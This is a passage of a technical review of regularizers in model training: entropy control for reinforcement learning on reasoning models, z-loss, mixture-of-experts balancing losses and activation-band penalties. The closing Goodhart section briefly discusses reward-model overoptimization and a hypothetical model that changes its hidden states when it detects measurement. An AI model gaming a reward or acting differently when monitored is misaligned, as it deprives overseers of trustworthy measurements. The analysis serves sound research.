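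The bonus goes only to hard questions. If $g$ is the share of sampled answers that are correct, the coefficient for a question is

$$\lambda = \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\ \rho - g)}{\rho}$$

At the default $\rho = 0.2$, a question the model never solves gets the full $\alpha$, one it solves 10% of the time gets half of $\alpha$, and one it solves at least 20% of the time gets zero.

The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and the percentage solved in at least one of 32 attempts. Clip-Cov is an alternative method that blocks the update for a few tokens that have both high probability and high advantage.

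| Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | AER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.9 / 64.0 | 50.1 / 70.6 | 51.1 / 72.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.0 / 66.0 | 55.0 / 75.2 | 55.4 / 76.0 |

AER beats GRPO by a large margin, but it leads Clip-Cov by one point or less on single attempts. Two of the four benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, have only 30 problems each.

Tests of the separate parts support the feedback rule more clearly. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a tuned fixed coefficient averaged 48.8%, feedback toward the target without the difficulty adjustment averaged 53.5%, and the full method averaged 55.4%.

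The best result, 55.8%, came from $\rho = 0$, which applies the bonus only to questions where every sampled answer is wrong. GRPO has no reward gradient on these questions, so the bonus and the reward never act on the same question. This suggests that much of the trouble with entropy bonuses comes from applying them where the reward already provides a useful signal.

Researchers disagree about the right target. Zhang and colleagues found the best accuracy at 40% of the initial entropy. Accuracy was slightly lower at 50–60%, and worse at 30% or less and above 80%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* used a similar controller on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose initial entropy was about 0.37 nats. Holding entropy at that level gave an average accuracy of 45.4%. A target of 0.2 nats, about 55% of the initial level, gave 43.1%, below the 45.0% from GRPO with no entropy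 control. The studies used different models and training data, so a fraction that works for one model may not suit another.

### Constraints in the output activation

Kang and colleagues removed the entropy term from the objective and built the constraint into the network's last step, its output activation. Their method, ERA, is easiest to follow for a robot controller that chooses $D$ movements at once, each from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The network outputs weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, and the activation sets

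$$\ln \sigma_i = \ln \sigma_{\max} - B\,w_i \qquad B = D\ln\big(\sigma_{\max}\sqrt{2\pi e}\big) - H_0$$

Here $B$ is the amount by which entropy at maximum noise exceeds the target $H_0$. Since the weights sum to 1, the total entropy equals $H_0$ unless a lower limit on $\sigma_i$ keeps it higher. Training can change only how the network divides the randomness among the movements. The researchers raise $H_0$ slightly to compensate for the limits on how far a robot can move.

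Adding ERA to Soft Actor-Critic improved performance by more than 30% on HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Dropping the entropy term without adding ERA performed worse in other simulated tasks, so the constraint itself contributed.

A similar activation for image classifiers, with a minimum entropy of 1.2 nats, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 74.75% to 75.44%, with a reported uncertainty of about 0.4 points on each figure. The baseline already used label smoothing at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which favours an entropy of about 1.0 nats with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so ERA required only about 0.2 nats more.

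Language models needed a different design because most tokens in ordinary text are nearly certain, and forcing randomness on all of them corrupts the answer. Kang and colleagues therefore apply the activation only during the update, not while the model generates answers. For answers with a positive advantage, if entropy is too low, the activation multiplies the logits by $k = 2$ and divides the advantage by $k$.

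This sharpens the distribution used in the calculation, but it tends to raise real entropy because it shifts the update toward rare tokens. The update raises a sampled token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability. Sharpening turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.94 and 0.06, so this factor falls from 0.20 to 0.06 for the common token and grows from 0.80 to 0.94 for the rare one.

ERA raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 45.7% to 50.2%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version's from 29.8% to 34.0%. The reported 37.4% improvement on AIME 2025 is relative. Accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.9%, or about 1.4 more problems out of 30.

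### Changing the clipping or the advantages

Petrenko and colleagues designed two controllers that add no entropy term to the loss. ADAPO adjusts the clipping rule, starting from an upper limit of 1.28. When entropy is below its initial value, it widens the allowance above 1 by 5%, up to a limit of 1.32, and when entropy is above that value it narrows the allowance, down to 1.20. REPO adjusts the advantages:

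$$A'(a) = A(a) - \beta\,\big(\ln\pi(a) - \mathbb{E}[\ln\pi]\big)$$

A positive $\beta$ lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. The controller doubles the strength of this correction while entropy is too low and halves it while entropy is too high. It can also reverse the correction's sign, so unlike AER, it can push entropy in either direction.

Petrenko and colleagues prove that one version of REPO is equivalent to an entropy bonus estimated from the sampled tokens alone. It rewards the same quantity as an ordinary entropy bonus but uses less memory, because it doesn't require storing a score for every token in the vocabulary.

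The experiments used models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on AIME mathematics problems and on AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy. Those trained with REPO and ADAPO kept their entropy steady and scored higher than models trained with the unmodified methods. The benefit was clearer when training moved on to a second task. On average over three runs each, models whose entropy had collapsed during mathematics training learned AppWorld poorly, and the reverse order gave the same pattern.

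The best AppWorld result, however, came from an algorithm that has no explicit entropy control and uses each batch of answers for only one update. With the more precise number format, the 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79% on the normal test and 71% on the harder one. Avoiding a cause of collapse may therefore work better than correcting entropy afterwards, although waiting for fresh answers before each update slows training on large clusters.

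*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* provides the broadest comparison, with many variants of GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One of them gives tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy falls below 0.2 nats. Another, Entropy-Adv, adds an entropy term to the advantages. All the models trained on mathematics only, and the table shows percentages:

| Method | Entropy (nats) | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, any of 64 | Code, one attempt |
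|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-Adv | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 7.9 |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| Feedback on the bonus, initial entropy as target | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
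| Non-positive advantages only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 3.6 |

The two best methods on single attempts at mathematics differ by only 0.2 points, although one has 11 times the entropy of the other. Methods with higher entropy tend to solve more problems in 64 attempts, as wider exploration should allow. On code, accuracy tends to fall as entropy rises, with a rank correlation of −0.89, possibly because one stray token can break a program. Entropy alone therefore can't identify the best model, which depends on the task and the number of attempts.

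Entropy-Adv's name is also a poor guide to its effect. Its entropy term was meant to encourage exploration, but it made the collapse slightly worse.

The precise choice of tokens may matter less for accuracy than Clip-Cov's design suggests. Removing the gradient from a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages gave 44.9% accuracy on mathematics and an entropy of 0.058, while Clip-Cov reached 45.0%. Clip-Cov did more to maintain entropy. In Verma's 4-billion-parameter search agent, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse, while adding Clip-Cov made entropy settle into a steady range. Verma's results come from individual runs, and Verma partly interpolated the plotted curves.

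### What an average of 1 bit can hide

Suppose a controller holds average entropy at 1 bit (0.69 nats) per token. A model can meet this target by giving two options equal probability at every token. It can also meet it by giving one option all the probability at half the tokens (0 bits each) and giving four options equal probability at the other half (2 bits each).

Over ten tokens, both models have 1,024 equally likely outputs, so a target for average entropy treats them as equal. But the second can be far more useful, because it can copy a five-digit number without error and vary only its choice of method. If the first model has one right and one wrong option for each digit, it copies the number correctly once in 32 attempts on average.

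Kang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by averaging entropy over only the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each answer. By this measure, the first model scores 1 bit and the second 2 bits. But the average still doesn't show whether the uncertain tokens are the ones where a choice makes sense.

### Entropy from the tail of the vocabulary

A second problem comes from the number of tokens. Take a vocabulary of 150,000 and give one token a probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over all the others. The entropy is

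$$-0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln\frac{149{,}999}{0.1} \approx 0.09 + 1.42 = 1.52 \text{ nats}$$

Two good, equally likely continuations give an entropy of only 0.69 nats, and four give 1.39. By this measure, a model with one sensible continuation and a one-in-ten chance of writing a random token explores more than a model with four good continuations.

Low targets have the same loophole. Spreading 1.15% of the probability over the whole vocabulary gives an entropy of 0.2 nats, the target in the AER example above. If every token had this distribution, only about one in 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would contain no random tokens.

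*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang et al., October 2026) gives a formal result on this sensitivity to the tail. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability $\pi$ is $-(1 + \ln\pi)$, which grows as the token becomes less likely. Moving a little probability from a token at 0.9 to one at a billionth raises entropy about nine times as much as moving it to one at 0.1.

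For a vocabulary of size $V$ and a small threshold $\delta$, at most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more. The rest form the tail, and the derivatives there add up to at least

$$\sum_{\pi(a)<\delta} \big|1+\ln\pi(a)\big| \ \ge\ \Big(V-\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)\,\big|1+\ln\delta\big|$$

Qwen2.5-7B has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so with $\delta = 0.0001$ the tail has at least 142,064 tokens and the bound is about 1.2 million. In practice the tail is larger, because fewer than five tokens on average had a probability above one in a million. The sum applies at every position, so the total also grows with the length of the answer.

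However, the bound overstates the effect on training, because training changes logits, and a token's probability responds to its logit roughly in proportion to the probability itself. The gradient of entropy with respect to a logit is $-\pi(\ln\pi + H)$, which is tiny for an unlikely token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.9, one alternative has almost all the rest, and the tail has one millionth in total. The bonus then pushes the alternative up about 8,000 times as hard as the tail tokens combined. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound leaves this factor out.

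The bonus pushes the tail up harder as the tail gains probability, so its effect can start out almost harmless and then accelerate. In the example with 0.1 in the tail, the combined upward push is 1.27, more than six times the push on the alternative in the previous example. This would fit the sudden explosions seen under large coefficients. Hu and colleagues observed one at a coefficient of 0.05, with the output drifting toward a uniform distribution.

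Their experiment provides more direct evidence than the bound. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with three versions of the objective and measured accuracy on AIME 2024:

| Entropy bonus | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.92% |
| Over the full vocabulary | 53.23% |
| Over likely tokens only | 58.13% |

Excluding the tail removed the harm, which supports the explanation. But the bonus over likely tokens scored only 0.2 points higher than no bonus, so it had no clear benefit. The researchers did not repeat the training runs. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the 4.7-point loss corresponds to about 1.4 problems.

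Hu and colleagues' own method, Info-GRPO, encourages variety between answers instead of between tokens. It adds a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the training prompts. It rewards low entropy on the prompts with a number and, at half the strength, high entropy on the original prompts. The model can then use different approaches for different numbers while keeping entropy low within each.

Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 62.08%. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 62.5% under GRPO to 66.0%, although the gain on the weaker Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.2 points. Token entropy fell faster than under GRPO, but answers differed more in meaning between prompts with different numbers than between prompts with the same number. A controller based only on token entropy would have treated this run as closer to collapse than the GRPO run. It is uncertain how much the random numbers contribute,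 because Hu and colleagues did not test the method with the same number in every prompt.

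## Limits on the size and balance of activations

Output entropy depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities, the entropy and the task loss unchanged, so the task loss does not keep logits small. Many large training runs therefore add a loss that penalizes the overall level of the logits. Training for mixture-of-experts models often includes another loss, which spreads tokens among the experts. Some recent proposals also keep the activity of individual units within a set range.

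### z-loss and rounding error

For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens with logits $l_1, \dots, l_V$, the probabilities and the z-loss are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{Z} \qquad Z = \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{l_j} \qquad R_z = \lambda\,(\ln Z)^2$$

Google researchers introduced z-loss in 2022 while training the language model PaLM. Its weight $\lambda$ is usually 0.0001. The task loss constrains everything about the logits except a constant added to all of them. Adding $c$ to every logit adds $c$ to $\ln Z$, so the z-loss controls that constant.

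The overall level of the logits matters because computers store numbers with limited precision. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) gives an example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers between 128 and 256 are 1 apart, so 128.5 is rounded to 128 and the probability falls to 0.091. If all eleven logits were 120 lower, bfloat16 would store them exactly.

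*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drift to the optimiser. Token $i$'s logit is the dot product of the last hidden state $h$ with the token's output embedding $e_i$. The task gradient on that logit is $p_i - 1$ for the correct token and $p_i$ for the others, where $p_i$ is the token's predicted probability. These gradients sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average output embedding unchanged. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. That measure differs between common and rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the average embedding drifts.

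In exact arithmetic this drift would be harmless. To test whether rounding causes the damage, Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters at a high learning rate and varied only the precision of the output layer. Runs with the lowest precision failed first, runs with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later, and runs with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable, although their logits grew too. Rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. Adding z-loss to the mixed-precision runs kept this error bounded and prevented the failure in all five repetitions.

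These failures can waste a lot of compute because a run may look normal for most of training and then get steadily worse without recovering. Chen and colleagues produced them in small models by using unusually high learning rates, so it is less certain how often they would occur in a large run with ordinary settings.

### How z-loss can be zero while logits drift

The z-loss is zero whenever $Z = 1$, and many sets of logits satisfy that condition. Stollenwerk and colleagues point to an extreme case with one logit at 0 and all the others falling toward minus infinity. With their vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, putting the others at −100 gives

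$$\ln Z \approx 50{,}303 \times e^{-100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-39}$$

The z-loss is effectively zero even though the average logit is about −100, and it would stay so if the other logits moved to −1,000. The gradient of the z-loss on logit $i$ is $2\lambda\,p_i \ln Z$, so it is tiny for a token with negligible probability and zero for every token when $Z = 1$.

At the other extreme, all the logits equal $-\ln V$, or −10.8 for this vocabulary. This is the highest average any solution can have, so z-loss never centres the logits on zero. In Stollenwerk and colleagues' experiments, the average logit under z-loss settled at negative values.

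This loophole is probably less dangerous than it looks, because the logits that z-loss leaves unbounded are mostly those whose rounding errors matter least. When $\ln Z = 0$, each logit equals the logarithm of its token's probability. A logit of −130 belongs to a token with a probability below $10^{-56}$, and rounding that logit by half a unit has no visible effect on the output. The task loss also penalises a model that is almost certain of the wrong token.

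### Centring the output embeddings

Stollenwerk and colleagues control the average output embedding, $\mu$, directly. The average logit for a hidden state $h$ is $\mu \cdot h$. Their first method, which has no weight to tune, subtracts $\mu$ from every output embedding after each training step. This shifts all the logits for a given hidden state by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. Their second method adds an auxiliary loss, $\lambda \lVert\mu\rVert^2$, which keeps $\mu$ small without forcing it to zero.

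Centring also leaves the logits unbounded because it does not change their spread. Half could rise to 1,000 and half fall to −1,000 while the average stays at zero. Centring can still prevent large logits if they come mainly from all the logits drifting together, and the experiments support this explanation.

The researchers trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each method they report learning-rate sensitivity, which is the average amount by which the final loss at the seven rates exceeds the best loss. Soft-capping applies a smooth cap of 30 to each logit, the same cap that brought runaway attention scores under control in an earlier section.

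| Parameters | No safeguard | z-loss | Soft-capping | Loss on the average | Centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

z-loss helped greatly, but some runs with it still diverged at the highest learning rates. Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute this to its weaker hold on the largest logit. They rank the last three methods as equal because divergence is partly random and small differences mean little.

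The comparison uses z-loss at its customary weight of 0.0001, which was a poor choice. Raising the weight to 0.1 cut the sensitivity of the 57-million-parameter model from 0.235 to 0.047. For the largest model, sensitivity only fell from 0.109 to 0.101, still well above the value for centring. At a weight of 100, z-loss ruined training, while the loss on the average embedding was stable at every weight tested from 0.0001 to 100. The two losses differ because a zero average does not worsen the model's predictions. Pushing $\ln Z$ to zero for every context need not worsen them in principle either, but the network has to learn a different adjustment for each hidden state.

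Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters, retuning Adam for the output layer and adding either centring or z-loss. With either addition, training still diverged at the highest learning rate. It stayed stable when they replaced Adam in that layer alone with gradient descent with momentum, which preserves the zero sum.

z-loss nevertheless remains in use. Chen and colleagues note that the 2026 recipe of Marin, an open project for training language models, includes it and that removing it made results substantially worse.

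### Routing and the balancing loss

Models with many experts need a different kind of control. For each token, the router compares the hidden state $u_t$ with a learned vector $w_i$ for each expert and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_{t,i} = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot w_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{u_t \cdot w_j}}$$

The token goes to the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities.

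*Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao et al., 2025) shows mathematically why this system tends toward routing collapse. The task gradient moves $w_i$ toward tokens on which expert $i$ does better than the other selected experts. The size of this update is proportional to $p_{t,i}$, so an expert that the router already prefers gets larger updates. Since unselected experts get no gradient, a small early advantage can keep growing.

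The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss on two statistics. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$ and $P_i$ the average probability that the router gives that expert over all tokens. With one expert per token, the loss is

$$R_{\text{bal}} = n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Training needs both statistics because $f_i$ is a count. A tiny change to the router's weights usually leaves every count the same, so $f_i$ has no useful gradient. $P_i$ changes smoothly with the weights, so the loss can lower each expert's average probability in proportion to $f_i$.

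If the two statistics are equal, the loss measures balance correctly. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) points out that the loss then equals $n$ divided by the effective number of experts, $1/\sum_i P_i^2$. This effective number is the participation ratio from the section on dimensionality, applied to the experts' shares of the work. The loss is 1 when balance is perfect and $n$ when everything goes to one expert.

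### A two-expert example

The statistics can differ, however, because $f_i$ depends only on which expert has the highest probability, while $P_i$ depends on all the probabilities. Suppose there are two experts and each token goes to one of them. Expert 1 receives 60% of the tokens, each with a probability of 0.51, and expert 2 receives the other 40%, each with a probability of 1. Then

$$P_1 = 0.6 \times 0.51 = 0.306 \qquad P_2 = 0.6 \times 0.49 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.694$$

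$$R_{\text{bal}} = 2\,(0.6 \times 0.306 + 0.4 \times 0.694) \approx 0.92$$

The uneven split has a lower loss than perfect balance. Expert 1 is busier, but its average probability is low because it only narrowly wins each of its tokens. Keeping the same two probabilities and changing the shares gives these values:

| Tokens to expert 1 | Tokens to expert 2 | Balancing loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
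| 60% | 40% | 0.92 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.02 |

Even when expert 1 receives every token, the loss is only 2% above its value at perfect balance. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026) also notes that balanced routing does not minimise this kind of loss globally.

Training does not simply settle at the lowest value, though, because each step treats the token counts as fixed. With a 60/40 split, the loss is $0.8 + 0.4P_1$, so the gradient lowers $P_1$. Once the tokens with a probability of 0.51 for expert 1 fall below 0.5, they switch to expert 2. The gradient initially pushes in the right direction, but in this example it overshoots because all those tokens switch together. A loss of 0.92 therefore does not mean that the load is better than balanced. Counting the tokens sent to each expert measures the balance directly.

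The loss also depends on how $P_i$ is defined. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the selected experts only. With one expert per token, $P_i$ equals $f_i$, and the 60/40 split has a loss of 1.04. But the selected expert's probability is always 1, so the loss has no gradient. This version can therefore only train a router that selects at least two experts per token.

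### What balance can cost

The balancing loss can also reach its target while tokens remain close to the boundary between experts. When the counts are exactly even, every $f_i$ is $1/n$ and the loss is 1 whatever the probabilities are. The loss pushes tokens away from a busy expert only until enough of them have switched to another. After that, only the task loss can move them further from the boundary.

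Hua and colleagues argue that tokens consequently gather near these boundaries. A token there may switch experts repeatedly during training, which gives each expert inconsistent examples, and slight noise in the input can change its route later. They illustrate the gathering only with a schematic drawing. They also show routing probabilities from a trained model, but for just one input sequence, which is weak evidence of how common the problem is. These probabilities are less decisive than under their own router, which groups hidden states into clusters and assigns the clusters to experts without using the task loss.

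Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, examined whether experts lost specialisation when three existing models were fine-tuned on subjects such as mathematics and code. The balancing loss made the load on experts more even. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a measure of how far the busiest expert exceeds the average load ended at 2.48 with the loss and 6.14 without it. But models trained with this as the only added loss did worse on the tasks than models trained with no added loss.

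Guo and colleagues then kept the balancing loss and added two more terms. One pushes the outputs of different experts for the same token toward right angles, and the other rewards routing scores that vary between tokens. Overlap between the experts fell by up to 45%, and the load stayed as balanced as before. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, accuracy rose from 15.7% to 35.0% in one model and from 82.3% to 87.6% in another. Experts can therefore become more specialised while still being used evenly, but the balancing loss alone does not make them more specialised.

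Balancing losses are poorly suited to fine-tuning. A set of mathematics problems may need only some of the experts that a model developed while training on general text, so forcing the model to use all its experts evenly sends many tokens to experts with little relevant training.

Candocia and colleagues could measure this mismatch because they generated their own data. Each input came from one of six clusters, and each cluster followed its own linear rule. They fitted 16 linear experts and added a penalty on uneven use. Without the penalty, the effective number of experts was 6.09, close to the true six. A mild penalty raised it to about 7.0 without lowering the success rate of training. Strong penalties cut that rate from 100% to between 25% and 45%, even though the six clusters were equally common.

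Uneven use also let the researchers shrink the models. After training without the penalty, they could delete all but about six of the 16 experts with little loss of accuracy, but the strongly balanced models needed nearly all of them. These experiments used simple experts that can all contribute to every prediction, so they do not reproduce the lack of training for unselected experts in a large language model.

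Some evidence also suggests that balancing leaves much of the specialisation intact. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* tested a language model trained with the standard balancing loss by sending each token to its middle-ranked experts instead of its top-ranked ones. The average loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25. It would have risen little if balancing had made the experts interchangeable. The paper interprets this result as a sign that equal traffic does not make experts equally competent on the tokens they might receive.

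Its proposed training method gives more weight to errors from experts with high losses. Under the same forced misrouting, the added loss was 4.3% smaller. The method still benefited from the balancing loss, averaging 55.2% on seven benchmarks with it and 54.5% without it.

### Adjusting a routing bias outside the gradient

Another response is to take balancing out of the loss. Each expert gets a bias $b_i$, which the router adds to its score only when it selects experts. The weights that combine the experts' outputs still use the original scores. After each batch, a simple rule adjusts the biases. In Jiang and colleagues' version, it is

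$$b_i \leftarrow b_i - \eta\,(\text{load}_i - \kappa)$$

where load$_i$ is the fraction of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\kappa$ is the fraction it would receive under perfect balance. An overloaded expert becomes harder to select, and an underloaded one becomes easier to select.

This rule uses the counts directly, so low average probabilities cannot offset an uneven load. In the two-expert example, it would lower the bias of expert 1 and raise that of expert 2, however narrowly expert 1 won its tokens. Once the biases differed by more than 0.02, all the tokens at 0.51 would switch at once and overload expert 2. Real tokens have more varied scores, but the size of each adjustment still matters.

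Jiang and colleagues chose this method partly because the gradient of a balancing loss reaches the whole network, so uneven routing in layer 10 would change the weights of layer 1, which have little to do with the problem. The bias rule changes only the biases. In their models of up to about 2 billion parameters, the load became nearly even only after they tuned the learning rates and starting weights of different parts of the network. With default settings, it stayed uneven at every learning rate they tried.

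The effect on performance is mixed. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, the bias rule did worse than the balancing loss at both model sizes:

| Total parameters | Balancing loss | Bias rule |
|---|---|---|
| 746 million | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| 10.3 billion | 66.3% | 64.3% |

The paper suggests that small batches may have hurt the bias rule in the smaller model, but the gap remained in the larger model, which used bigger batches. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning results vary by task. In one model, the bias rule scored higher than the balancing loss on GSM8K (21.3% to 15.7%), while in another it scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (27.4% to 35.8%).

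The bias rule is also meant to equalize expert use. It removes interference from the balancing gradient, but it still sends some tokens to experts they would not otherwise have reached. If uneven use would suit the data better, enforcing equal use in a different way does not solve that problem.

### Penalties on activation size

The most direct way to limit activations is to add their squared length to the loss:

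$$R_{\text{norm}} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert h_i\rVert^2$$

A network can lower this penalty without changing what it computes. If one layer multiplies its output by 0.1 and the next multiplies its input weights by 10, the result is the same and the penalty falls to a hundredth of its value. Many transformer layers already rescale their input to a standard size, so the second change may not be necessary.

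Such a penalty can still help keep activations within the range that a low-precision format stores well. But a small activation may hold as much information as a large one, and the penalty is lowest when every activation is zero, which only the task loss prevents. Adding a lower limit makes the penalty favor a target range. Several proposals use this idea, and their author calls them homeostatic, after the way a body keeps its temperature steady.

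### Latent energy inside a band

Ruffenach (2026), in *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, replaces the feed-forward units of small transformers with units that include randomness. For each input, a unit computes the mean $m$ and spread of a Gaussian distribution, draws a random vector from it and calculates its activation from that vector. The statistic under control is the latent energy, the average squared entry of the mean:

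$$E = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} m_j^2$$

Ruffenach argues that very low energy $E$ makes the random part of the network inactive and very high energy makes it unstable. A control term therefore keeps $E$ near a target and inside a band around it. A second term keeps each unit's distribution close to a learned expectation, called the prior.

A follow-up by Ruffenach (2026), *Agentic Control in Variational Language Models*, gives the settings in more detail. The target is 0.10, and the band penalty has a weight of 0.004. During training, a regulator also tracks how many units are below, inside or above the band and uses this feedback to keep them in range.

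The first paper's models have three layers of these units, and the deeper layers often ended up far from any moderate level. These are results from individual runs on a collection of short stories, where lower perplexity means better prediction:

| Run | Training and validation examples | Energy in layer 3 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19,900 | 0.000015 | 114.10 |
| B | 19,900 | 0.000013 | 112.36 |
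| v23 | 10,000 | 550.8 | 123.44 |
| v22, with added stabilisation | 10,000 | 13.8 | 124.06 |

Layer 3 was inactive in runs A and B. Layer 2 was active in run A, with an energy of 0.091, but inactive in run B, which predicted slightly better. In the other pair of runs, stabilisation cut layer 3's energy by a factor of 40, but layer 2's energy still reached 37.4 and perplexity did not improve. The differences in perplexity are 1.5% or less and could easily be chance, so they are not evidence that a well-regulated deep layer helps the model predict.

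An average over the whole network can hide these extremes. The overall latent energy of v23 was 1.53, despite the 550.8 in its third layer. Ruffenach therefore also reports the layers separately.

One possible reason inactive layers stayed inactive is that the gradient of latent energy fades near zero, as does the gradient of Hofmann and Mäder's penalty on stable rank. At an energy of 0.000015, the typical entry of $m$ is about 1/80 of its size at the target of 0.10, so a penalty linear in the energy would push the entries upward with only about 1/80 of the force it has near the target.

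Ruffenach's models predicted better than an ordinary network with the same overall design. With 2,000 examples, their perplexity was 198, against 255 for the ordinary network. But the ordinary network had no random units, so the comparison combines the effects of the band and the randomness. In a larger comparison, the ordinary network began to get worse on new text after the third of five passes through the data, a typical sign of overfitting. Random noise often reduces overfitting, even without a band. Isolating the band's effect would require training the same random units without it.

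Even a unit exactly on target may be useless. Suppose every entry of $m$ is 0.316 for every input. The latent energy is then 0.10, but the mean holds no information about the input. If the spread is constant too, the prior can match the whole distribution, which also satisfies that term. A floor on variance across inputs, like the one in VICReg, would penalise this unit, but a band on latent energy does not.

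The follow-up's small scale also limits what it can establish about language models in general. It uses 1% of a story dataset, a context of 24 tokens and fixed token embeddings from GPT-2. Its rule for choosing a checkpoint takes latent energy into account, so moderate latent energy in the final model partly reflects that choice.

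## How training can satisfy a statistic without the property behind it

A random unit can keep its latent energy exactly on target while encoding nothing about its input. Z-loss can be near zero while most logits drift, and an uneven load can lower a balancing loss. All three are cases of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, traces the law to the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

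Applied to an internal statistic, the law concerns the statistic $s$ and the property $g$ that it stands for, such as the amount of task-relevant information in the hidden states. The two may correlate across networks that were not trained on $s$. But training on $s$ produces networks that ordinary training would almost never produce, and the correlation need not hold in them. Gaming a statistic means reaching a good value of $s$ without $g$.

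### Four forms of the law

*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart needs only an imperfect correlation between $s$ and $g$. A network with a very high $s$ usually owes part of it to chance, so its $g$ is less far above average. In Arputharaj and colleagues' pooled image models, the correlation between RankMe and accuracy was at most 0.46. At that correlation, if the relation is linear, a model two standard deviations above average in RankMe is on average only 0.92 standard deviations above average in accuracy. Picking that model still helps, and the shortfall can be predicted from the correlation.

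Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a statistic outside the range in which it correlated with the property. For example, raising output entropy from near zero brings back alternative answers, but the maximum for Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary is $\ln 152{,}064 = 11.9$ nats, and a model reaches it only by choosing every token uniformly at random. The correlation can break down abruptly, which makes this failure harder to foresee than the regressional shortfall.

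In causal Goodhart, $s$ and $g$ share a cause, and raising $s$ doesn't change that cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned reward may favour length, and training on that reward then produces longer answers that are no better. For RankMe, the shared cause is often the network's width, which doesn't change when a loss raises RankMe.

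Adversarial Goodhart requires something that actively manipulates the measure. An example would be a model that recognised when someone was measuring its hidden states and changed them in response. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its own models, from 2022, as too weak for such strategies. The nearest measured case among the losses above is Sub-JEPA with adjustable projections, where the encoder and the projections adapted to each other and planning got much worse, though no strategy was involved.

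The damage from optimizing a statistic depends on its errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus an independent error, $M = G + \xi$, and study the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the options with the highest $M$. Under weak Goodhart, this correlation falls to zero and increasing $M$ further is useless, while under strong Goodhart it turns negative and increasing $M$ further does harm.

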